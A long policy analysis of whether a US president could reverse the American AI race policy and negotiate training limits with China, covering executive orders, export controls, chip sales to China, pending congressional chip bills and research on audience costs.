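She extended the work in *Between Two Fires*, a study of 2,951 executive orders issued from 1955 to 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, about a third, and substantially amended 330. An order's average chance of being revoked in any one year was only 1.1 per cent. The odds of revocation were 86 per cent lower when the opposing party controlled Congress than when the president's own party did. They were 83 per cent lower when 46 per cent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 per cent did, and 56 per cent lower in presidential election years. Neither divided government nor public disapproval significantly affected the odds of amendment, and election years reduced them by only 26 per cent.

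Thrower concludes that presidents amend an order instead of revoking it when they fear retaliation from Congress and the public. From January 2027 Trump will face a Democratic Congress. If he followed the usual pattern, he would amend Executive Order 14179 rather than revoke it, perhaps by adding agreed limits as an aim alongside leadership.

But the pattern is an average over half a century of orders, many on subjects that few voters noticed, and the data stop in 2013. An opposing Congress also deters a president mainly when it dislikes the change he wants to make. Many Democrats want AI slowed, so Trump might have less to fear from them than from his own party, and a measure of divided government does not capture opposition from a president's own party. He could also use a less visible directive, such as a memorandum, instead of an executive order. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution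 and Presidential Unilateralism* covers directives from 1946 to 2020 and finds that presidents facing an opposing Congress shifted towards these less visible forms.

### Rules, leases and loans

Agencies have less freedom than the president to change policy. To change an ordinary regulation, an agency must usually publish a draft, answer the main objections and give reasons that will satisfy a judge. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely seriously on the old policy.

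The Court applied that test in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020). Trump's first administration had tried to end a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had been brought to the country as children from deportation. All the justices who reached the question accepted that the department could end it. But five of them found that officials had failed to consider whether to keep part of it, or that recipients had relied on it when they started careers, degrees and families. The department could have tried again with better reasons, but the programme was still in place when Trump left office seven months later.

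A data-centre company could make a similar argument if an agency repealed a rule that had sped up its permits. It would have to show that it had relied on the rule when it invested, which would be easy for a company with a half-built site. The agency could still win by explaining why the change was worth the loss, but the lawsuit might last for much of a president's term.

Export controls are largely free of these constraints. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts the Commerce Department's work on export controls from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce can tighten or loosen the chip rules without first publishing a draft, and neither Nvidia nor its critics can ask a court to find the change arbitrary. The president must notify one committee in each chamber in advance and explain his reasons, but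 he does not need their consent. A company could still claim in court that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute.

Lawyers have questioned export controls' exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) for decades. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called the exemption in the previous export law unnecessary and recommended its repeal. Congress wrote it into the new law anyway. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared all cross-border trade to be a matter of foreign affairs, which the APA also partly exempts. Trade lawyers doubted that judges would defer to him, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025). His declaration made little difference to export controls, which already had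 their own exemption.

Trump's officials soon used that freedom to abandon a rule that Biden's Commerce Department had issued in January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for AI chip sales. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A president could relax the controls on chip sales to China just as quickly, unless Congress first writes them into law.

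The government supports data centres partly through permits and contracts. An agency can usually revoke a permit only for reasons listed in the law behind it, and the holder can sue. It can break a lease or a loan agreement, but the company can then claim damages. In the 1990s, two oil companies sued over their federal leases after Congress passed a law that held up exploration off North Carolina. In Mobil Oil v. United States (2000), the Supreme Court made the government return the $156 million the companies had paid. The government can dispose of shares more easily. It has owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since August 2025 and could sell, though it might get a poor price if its own limits on AI had frightened investors.

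These arrangements cover only part of the build-out, because private companies own most American data centres. Cancelling federal support also would not remove what has already been built, just as the finished sections of Trump's border wall remained after Biden paused work on it in 2021.

### Repeal creates no limits

Most of the race policy removes obstacles for AI companies or helps them build. Revoking it would end that help, but it would not give the president any power to stop a company from training a larger model.

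In the executive order on AI security that he signed on 2 June 2026, Trump did not claim the power to make developers get government approval for their models. Under the order, the government asks developers for access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, but developers may decline. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

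National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls this clause an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing. A later president could remove the clause, but he would still have no power to require licenses, because no statute gives him that power.

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order in May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. The White House cancelled the event, Lennett reports, after an overnight pressure campaign by technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the May draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and an early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory. These companies delayed an order they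 would have been free to ignore, so a president who proposed a binding limit should expect much more resistance from them, although since the midterms he might also find more support elsewhere.

The administration kept its approach in September. When it published its accord with six companies, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A voluntary accord can achieve something while all the companies want to comply, but a president who had promised China a limit would need the power to enforce it on a company that refused.

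### Powers he could borrow

Without a statute on AI development, a president would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, which courts have become less willing to allow. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A ceiling on frontier AI would affect companies worth trillions of dollars, so judges would look for a law that plainly permitted it.

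**The Defense Production Act**, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders first. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Biden used it to make developers report on their largest models, and a successor could probably do so again. A bolder president might try to allocate computing power away from frontier training. The act allows some control of civilian markets, but only if the president finds that a material is scarce, that defence needs it, and that he cannot otherwise obtain it without serious disruption. AI chips might count as scarce, but it would be harder to argue that defence needed them if the purpose was to leave them idle. Congress must also periodically renew most of the act's powers.

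**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 lets a president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to stop Americans from funding Chinese laboratories or Chinese firms from renting American computers. It is much less suited to restricting an American company that trains a model in Texas with American money. Government lawyers could point to the foreign investors who own parts of some American laboratories, but that is a weak basis for regulating a whole industry. In Learning Resources v. Trump, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. Judges are therefore unlikely to read that word as letting him cap domestic research.

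**Export controls** give a president more power. They cover software and technology as well as goods, and they can apply when a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States. Biden's rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (weights are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run). Trump's officials abandoned that rule, but in June 2026 they used export-control law to impose the two-week ban on two of Anthropic's models. Export controls are probably the quickest lawful way to disrupt the release of a frontier model, because they are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA).

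Export control law covers only what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so a developer could keep training a model and using it at home with American staff. Companies might also challenge the controls on free speech grounds. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, whose export the government then controlled. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights.

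**Procurement** gives the president influence over companies that want federal business. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. A successor could keep this mechanism but change the policy, so that suppliers would lose their contracts for exceeding an agreed limit on training. The Pentagon had already gone further in 2026 by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware.

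But a company could refuse the contracts and keep training. Courts have also limited how far a president can use purchasing to make general policy. In 2022 and 2023 several federal appeals courts ruled against Biden's requirement that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, because they did not think procurement law gave him such broad power. A condition on AI training would be easier to defend if it concerned the safety of the systems the government was buying than if it governed everything else the supplier did.

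Together these powers would let a president demand information, hold up releases and punish some suppliers. In an emergency that might be enough for a few weeks, since a company might rather comply than fight the government in court while the public was frightened. For a lasting limit, Congress would have to authorise a ceiling or a licence, set penalties, and pay for inspectors with a right to enter data centres. An agreement with China would not remove the need for legislation. A president can sign an executive agreement on his own, but it gives him little new power over private companies. Even a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate may not bind them directly. The Supreme Court held in Medellín v. Texas (2008) that a treaty is enforceable as law in American courts only if its terms provide for that or Congress passes a law to carry it out.

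### A promise the next president can break

A president who limited AI by directive could not assure Beijing that his successor would keep the limit. If the successor dropped it after two years, Chinese laboratories that had held back would have lost time they could not recover, while American companies, with better chips, could speed up again faster. Xi might therefore refuse a deal, ask for more in return, or sign and keep a secret programme as insurance. The president would then have suffered the political damage of a reversal and gained little Chinese restraint.

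The nuclear agreement with Iran supports this worry. Obama joined it in 2015 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. Trump left it in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

Presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A statute that capped AI training would be more durable than a treaty, because a president would need majorities in both chambers to repeal it.

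But a promise can be worth having even if either side can withdraw it. Each country would keep to a limit as long as the other did, because leaving would free its rival to leave too. Xi can change Chinese policy without asking a court or an opposition party, so the two countries would be taking similar risks. A president may also find it easier to defend a limit at home if he can show that the US is free to leave if China cheats.

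A training limit might also gain supporters after it took effect. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model of interest groups to challenge the assumption that a directive is easy to reverse. A president's action can strengthen groups that were too weak to win in Congress and reduce opposition, so that his successor faces different politics. Companies that had adapted their business to the limit might not want to pay for another race, and firms that sold monitoring equipment would want to keep their customers. The same process has been building support for the race policy, which has helped data-centre companies grow richer and more influential.

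This reply works best for limits that each side can check and whose collapse would do little harm. It is much weaker if one country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the limits, because the other could not retaliate in time. A president acting alone would therefore do better to offer short-term limits, such as a six-month cap on the largest training runs, and both governments would renew them only after inspections. Xi would not have to trust whoever wins the 2028 election, but he would still have to believe that the current president could make American companies comply. If a company refused, the president would probably need Congress's help to stop it.

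## Chip sales to China and the response of Congress

Trump has already loosened one part of the race policy. Twice in 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China chips that American officials had been withholding, and neither decision needed a vote in Congress. Members of both parties objected. Their response is the closest available evidence of how much a reversal might hurt a president politically, though Trump did not ask China to accept limits on AI in return. For more than a year his decisions did him almost no political harm. Then in November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia turned many Republicans against the sales, and by early December Congress was close to taking away much of his power to approve them.

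### The H20 ban and its withdrawal

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, giving it too little computing power to fall under the export rules that Biden's officials tightened in 2023. The chip still has fast memory, which makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sales stopped, and the company wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and orders.

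Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied Trump against the ban, and in July the administration promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, protested in a letter to Lutnick, and Democratic senators sent their own protest. A group of former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked for the ban to be restored. Congress passed no law in response, and it is hard to identify anything that Trump lost. Chinese regulators, who discouraged companies from buying the chip, did more to hold up the trade than Congress did.

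### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Senate added it to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law to which members attach other bills because it nearly always passes. Senators approved that version by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

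The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland later reported that Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, to remove Banks's measure. Banks has since said that the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The negotiators left the measure out, MeriTalk reported, and Trump signed the defence law on 18 December. Congress had similarly given way to him in 2018 over penalties on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

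Trump made his larger concession before that bill reached him. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20 by the measure in American export rules, and is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials arranged to collect the money as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Tom's Hardware article *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the fee as part of the new export rules.

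Most Republicans stayed quiet, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. But Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act within two weeks. His committee oversees export controls, and his bill would make the administration notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that it would cover any processor at least as capable as the H20. Several other Republican chairs sponsored the bill, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. House Democrats introduced their own chip bill at almost the same time.

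Trump also gave a little ground on policy. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) includes a statement in which Banks's office claimed that the administration's H200 rule of January 2026 had adopted the core principles of his GAIN AI Act. Banks had reason to present a defeat as a partial success, but a president who defeats a bill in Congress may still adopt parts of it, if only to discourage its supporters from trying again.

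### What changed in November 2026

The suspected spy in the scandal over which Huang briefly lost his job was a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. It changed its mind by 23 November, after Vice President JD Vance joined Trump in pressing the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

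That intervention made Trump answerable for Nvidia's conduct in a way the licences alone had not. He owned at least $12 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, and the company had given $25 million towards his White House ballroom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia scandal widens rift between Trump and GOP*. Democrats said they would investigate the connection once they controlled Congress.

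A day after the reinstatement, no Republican in Congress had defended it. Mast, Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, wrote that the board's brief inquiry had not resolved the threats to national security. They also demanded answers about the "mass smuggling" of chips. Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, thought new limits were very likely.

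Mast had already embarrassed the administration on 19 November by releasing licensing records. They showed that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both buyers as Chinese military companies. As of May the two chipmakers had delivered none of these chips, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The administration was willing to sell chips on this scale, but these licences may have given Chinese laboratories little or no help.

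Meanwhile, the administration was tightening some controls itself. Its interim rule of 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, addressed the renting of chips in overseas data centres, which earlier rules had allowed because the chips never entered China. Eastland reported that the Commerce Department acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. This suggests that Commerce would not have gone so far alone. A week after the rule, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to them.

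Opinions differed on how serious the Republican revolt was. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution called it "a declaration of independence" by many Republicans. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, expected Republicans to support some export controls but to back off in the end. Lanhee Chen of Stanford University attributed the break to Republican concern about China and did not expect it to spread to other issues.

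Chen's explanation fits the record best, but it leaves out the timing. The H200 policy was nearly a year old when Republicans turned against it. By then, they had lost both chambers in the midterms, Nvidia's conduct had become a spy story, and Trump had intervened for a friend. Republican leaders also knew that Democrats would write the next chip bill if they did not finish this one by January. Any estimate of the political damage the chip sales did to Trump has to account for these circumstances. Republicans' silence in December 2025 suggests that the sales alone would have hurt him much less.

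### The three bills

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three chip bills into the final defence package for fiscal 2027. House and Senate leaders had already approved them, and Eastland's sources said Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree. As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the text, but people involved expected it within days. Earlier drafts and press accounts show what the bills were meant to do, but the final wording may differ.

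#### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast drafted the most detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill in June. It would apply to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the State Department could add other countries from an existing list. The rules would apply to a buyer if it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The rules would cover chips for data centres but not gaming chips.

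Mast divides the chips into two classes, mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores a little under 16,000.

| | "Restricted" chips | Other "covered" chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 21,000 or more, or 4,800 or more if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more, or very fast memory |
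| Examples | Blackwell, Vera Rubin | H200, H20 |
| Ban on sales to China | No end date | Until 14 days after Congress receives a strategy from Commerce |
| After the ban | Does not arise | Individual licences, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Licences that Commerce had already granted for covered chips would end when the bill became law, including any that remained from the 880,000. Commerce would then have to refuse every new application within one business day, until it had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and waited 14 days. The strategy would have to explain how the United States could win the AI race and assess whether China would stop developing its own chips if it could buy American ones. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could finish it in weeks if it wanted to allow sales, or prolong the ban by leaving it unfinished.

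After that, Commerce could license covered chips one sale at a time. It would have to send a committee in each chamber the proposed licence, with the number of chips, the buyer and the conditions. It would also have to certify that

- the buyer does not and will not support a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations;
- the sale will not leave American customers short of chips;
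- it will not reduce the American lead in total installed computing power;
- it will not harm national security.

Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this with the review of arms sales that Congress has conducted since 1976. That review is weak because a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them. Notice of a chip sale would therefore mainly give opponents time and publicity.

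Reports differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Lau and colleagues wrote that the version circulating in November would ban sales "permanently", while Eastland described a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell's calibre. The difference comes from the earlier drafts. Mast's ban on restricted chips has no end date, whereas Banks's office said in July that the Senate version extended Trump's existing ban for 18 months. Only the final text will show which one the negotiators chose. At least 18 months is the safer assumption, because Eastland's account is later and draws on people familiar with the negotiations.

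Even Mast's ban could weaken with time. The section he would add to export-control law contains no presidential waiver or sunset date, but it lets Commerce change the technical thresholds starting two years after the strategy arrives. Officials would first have to find that the change did not harm national security, consult the two committees and win a majority on an interagency panel. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, reports that on 1 December Trump suggested he was not against selling Blackwell chips to China once newer ones had made them "somewhat obsolete". Under Mast's text, he would have to wait for the thresholds to change, probably until after he left office.

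The bill would loosen some controls too. American companies that met security standards could send covered chips to their own data centres in most other countries without the usual licences if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. The version in the defence package is also meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. The Republican senator Dave McCormick supports that provision.

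#### The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported advanced chips to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring stocks. The bill is meant to catch smuggling through third countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November by announcing that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-location software.

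The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. Chinese chipmakers depend on equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, among others. The act would have American officials first negotiate with allied governments for matching restrictions. If that failed, the administration would have to apply American controls to the foreign companies' sales. An earlier draft would have banned those companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. Negotiators softened the ban to a requirement that the companies get American permission for each servicing job.

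A former Republican congressman argues against all three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence act that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to do the same. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

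His example also shows how long such a law can bind presidents. Congress did not let presidents move satellites off the munitions list again until the defence act for fiscal 2013, which kept restrictions on sending satellites to China.

### Passage and the veto

None of the three bills was law on 4 December. The House had passed its defence bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's version a week before the House vote, because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Both chambers still had to approve the common text, and Trump had to sign it.

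Eastland mentions no veto threat in the report of 4 December. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for changes while negotiators reconcile the two versions, and the chip bills had come through that stage with few changes. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwell chips. Banks described the AI Overwatch Act as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy", which made it easier for Trump to sign and let Republicans vote for it without admitting that they were taking power from him.

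If Trump vetoed the defence bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 members of the House and 67 senators at full attendance. Even if every Democrat in the outgoing Congress voted to override, about 75 House Republicans and 20 Republican senators would have to join them. The July vote in the House was far short of two-thirds, but members were then divided over defence spending, and the chip measures have much wider support.

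The best precedent is Trump's veto of the annual defence bill in December 2020, after he had lost the presidential election. He vetoed it partly because it did not remove a legal protection for internet companies. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. Many Republicans were unwilling to lose a defence bill over an unrelated dispute, and a veto over chip sales to China would be harder to defend to them.

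Trump could also try to delay until the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If the defence package reached him after about 21 December, it could expire without his signature before members had a chance to override him. The next Congress would have to start again, but with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted to override a veto, they would need at most 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them, so Trump might end up with a stricter law written by his opponents.

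A later president who wants the powers back would need Congress to repeal any outright ban, which takes a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Licences that the law leaves to him are much easier to defend, because he needs only a third of one chamber to sustain his veto of a resolution against them.

### An offer of chips for a limit on training

Suppose a president proposes that the United States and China cap the computing power used to train any one model, with inspectors in the largest data centres. To win China's agreement, he offers to license the sale of 200,000 H200 chips a year to two Chinese cloud companies, and later some Blackwell chips.

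Until the chip bills become law, the president could promise all of this without Congress, since the Commerce Department can change its licensing policy in days. He could release the chips in batches, each after a satisfactory report from the inspectors, and stop if China broke the cap. Members of Congress could protest, but to prevent the sales they would have to pass a new law, probably over his veto. Beijing would worry mainly that a later president might cancel the licences.

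If Congress enacted Mast's June text, the president could no longer offer the Blackwells, and could only promise to ask Congress to change the law or hope that officials would eventually raise the thresholds. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in about June 2028, so he could promise Blackwells from then on unless Congress extended it.

The president could still offer the H200s, but more slowly and with less certainty. His officials would first have to deliver the victory strategy and wait two weeks. They would then submit each licence to Congress with the required certifications. It would be especially awkward to certify that the sale did not reduce the American lead in installed computing power. A cap on Chinese training would not help with this, because the test compares how much computing power each country has, regardless of how it is used. Officials might argue that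 200,000 chips were too few to matter beside what American companies install each year. The cap would be more relevant to the certification on national security, because officials could say that a verified limit on Chinese models made the United States safer.

Congress might then pass a resolution against the sale, which the president could veto. The sale could proceed if more than a third of either chamber backed him. By then he would have spent a month or more defending a sale to named Chinese companies, and Chinese negotiators who had watched him struggle to deliver it would probably ask for something else instead.

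China may not want the chips enough to accept inspectors in exchange. Its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, and Huawei's growing output gives Chinese companies an alternative. Huawei's chips would also complicate verification. Tracking devices under the Chip Security Act could help locate American chips, but inspectors would need another way to account for chips made in China.

None of the three bills regulates what American laboratories may train, so a president could still offer to cap American models if China capped its own. If the bills became law, this would be the main concession he could still offer on AI, although he mostly lacks the power to impose such a cap on American companies. He could also offer concessions outside AI, such as lower tariffs.

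### Selling chips compared with sharing limits

Members of Congress who oppose the chip sales say that China gains computing power and gives up nothing in AI. A president who kept the chip controls while negotiating a mutual cap on training would avoid the charge of arming a rival, which united Republicans and Democrats in November.

Some critics might even welcome the combination of keeping chips at home and slowing AI in both countries. Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, complained that the administration had "rushed AI along without regulating safeguards" to beat China and had sold China the chips to catch up. That complaint would lose its force against a president who did both. But Romney has left the Senate, and Republicans who will face primary voters again have more to fear from appearing soft on China.

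Senate Democrats already include supporters of tighter chip controls and supporters of an agreement with Xi. On 1 December they re-elected Schumer, who favours the controls, as their leader over Van Hollen, who had led the request for an agreement, though the vote was not about China. In the House, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that wants to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. A president could probably find his first supporters for a mutual cap there, especially if he had already signed the chip bills.

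The sponsors of those bills would be harder to win over. They defend the controls by arguing that the United States has more and better computers than China and can use them to win. An equal cap on training would make much of that advantage useless, because American companies could not use their extra computing power to train larger models than their Chinese competitors could. Banks says that the winner of the race will determine "the future of global military superiority". Someone who believes that has reason to reject an equal cap even if China never receives another American chip.

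Nvidia helped Trump defeat the GAIN AI Act because it wanted to sell chips to China. It might also object to a limit on frontier training, which could reduce demand for its chips everywhere. Hawks and companies would then oppose the president together, which they did not do over the H20 or H200 decisions.

The fights over chips therefore only partly predict the opposition to a reversal. If a president sold chips to China in exchange for a cap, he should expect at least as much anger as in November 2026, and perhaps a new law to stop him. If he kept the controls, he would lose a bargaining tool with Beijing but could tell Congress that China had received nothing. Congress would find that easier to believe if he signed the chip bills before opening negotiations.

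## Whether voters punish a president for changing course

A president who kept the chip controls and offered China an equal cap on training would still have to explain why he had stopped trying to win, and opponents could replay his promises. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by making a public commitment and then breaking it. They have measured it mainly by asking Americans about imaginary military crises. In the two experiments whose results are easiest to compare, presidents who went back on their word without giving a reason lost between 12 and 22 percentage points of approval, while those who had a reason lost little or nothing.

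### Fearon's theory

In a crisis, each government knows better than its rival how willing it is to fight, and each gains by exaggerating. A threat that has no consequences for the government making it therefore reveals very little about its willingness to fight. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a public threat reveals more, because a leader who abandons it will suffer for it at home.

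Fearon modelled a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down rises as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who is bluffing has reason to back down early, while the audience cost is low. One who stays in after it has risen is probably willing to fight, and a rival who realises this may concede. Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships, because voters can punish a leader who retreats.

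According to the theory, a president who pledges to win the AI race makes it more likely that voters will punish him if he later accepts a limit. But if he signed a limit and publicly promised to keep it, voters would also punish him for breaking that promise. This might give Beijing some reassurance about an agreement that no statute protected, but only while he remained in office.

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) examines three conditions for audience costs: voters must dislike broken commitments (attitudes), leaders must expect that reaction (expectations), and voters must have some way to act on it (institutions). Trump is unusually safe from voters acting on their disapproval because he cannot run again.

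### What the experiments found

Michael Tomz of Stanford University ran the first well-known experiment on the subject, published in 2007. He asked more than a thousand American adults to read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. The United States did not fight in either case, so the difference in approval of the president measured the effect of the empty threat.

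The president lost 16 points over the empty threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues report in *Backing Out or Backing In* (2015) that 72 per cent of Tomz's respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's "saying one thing and doing another". The share falls to 61 per cent if we exclude those who thought he had been incompetent in misreading the situation.

In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether a good explanation would reduce the penalty for backing down from a threat. They told some respondents that the president had backed down after receiving new information that fighting was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. Of these respondents, 39 per cent approved of his actions, compared with 33 per cent of those told about a president who had never made a threat. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation may have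 cancelled the penalty without raising approval any further. Partisanship mattered less than the explanation.

Levy and his colleagues asked whether voters also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. If people dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish this president as well as one who promises to join a conflict and then stays out. Between June and August 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the US population. The researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups of about 370, and everyone read about the same kind of invasion.

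| What the president said | What he then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would send forces | Sent none | 29% |
| The US would send forces | Sent none, after new information | 65% |
| The US would send forces | Sent them | 53% |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent forces, after new information | 51% |

A president who threatened to fight and then backed out scored 22 points lower than one who had stayed out all along. A president who went to war after saying he would stay out scored 12 points lower than one who had threatened to fight and did. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 16 to 30 points for the first penalty and 4 to 19 for the second, so there is good evidence that both penalties exist, but their sizes are uncertain.

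The explanation affected approval far more than the direction of the change. A president who promised to send troops and then backed out without giving a reason had 29 per cent approval. One who backed out after new information had 65 per cent, 12 points more than a president who kept his word and sent troops. A president who abandoned the AI race would most resemble the presidents who backed out, because he would have promised to do something and then decided against it.

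He could not count on the same reward, however. Respondents were told as fact that the president had new information and that military experts agreed with him. A real president would have to persuade voters of this while David Sacks and others told them it was false. In a follow-up survey by Levy and his colleagues, new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on their own, intelligence by slightly more. A president could therefore do without a consensus, but he would need evidence that voters believed. The National Security Agency's classified tests of frontier models might supply some, though he would be asking voters to trust secret results just after he had broken a promise.

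Researchers disagree about why people punish inconsistency. When Levy and his colleagues asked follow-up questions, respondents were mainly concerned about whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. Their view of the president's competence had a smaller and less consistent effect. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), in which researchers summarize their own experiment, argues instead that a leader who backs down loses support mostly because he looks incompetent, and that earlier experiments exaggerated audience costs by leaving this out.

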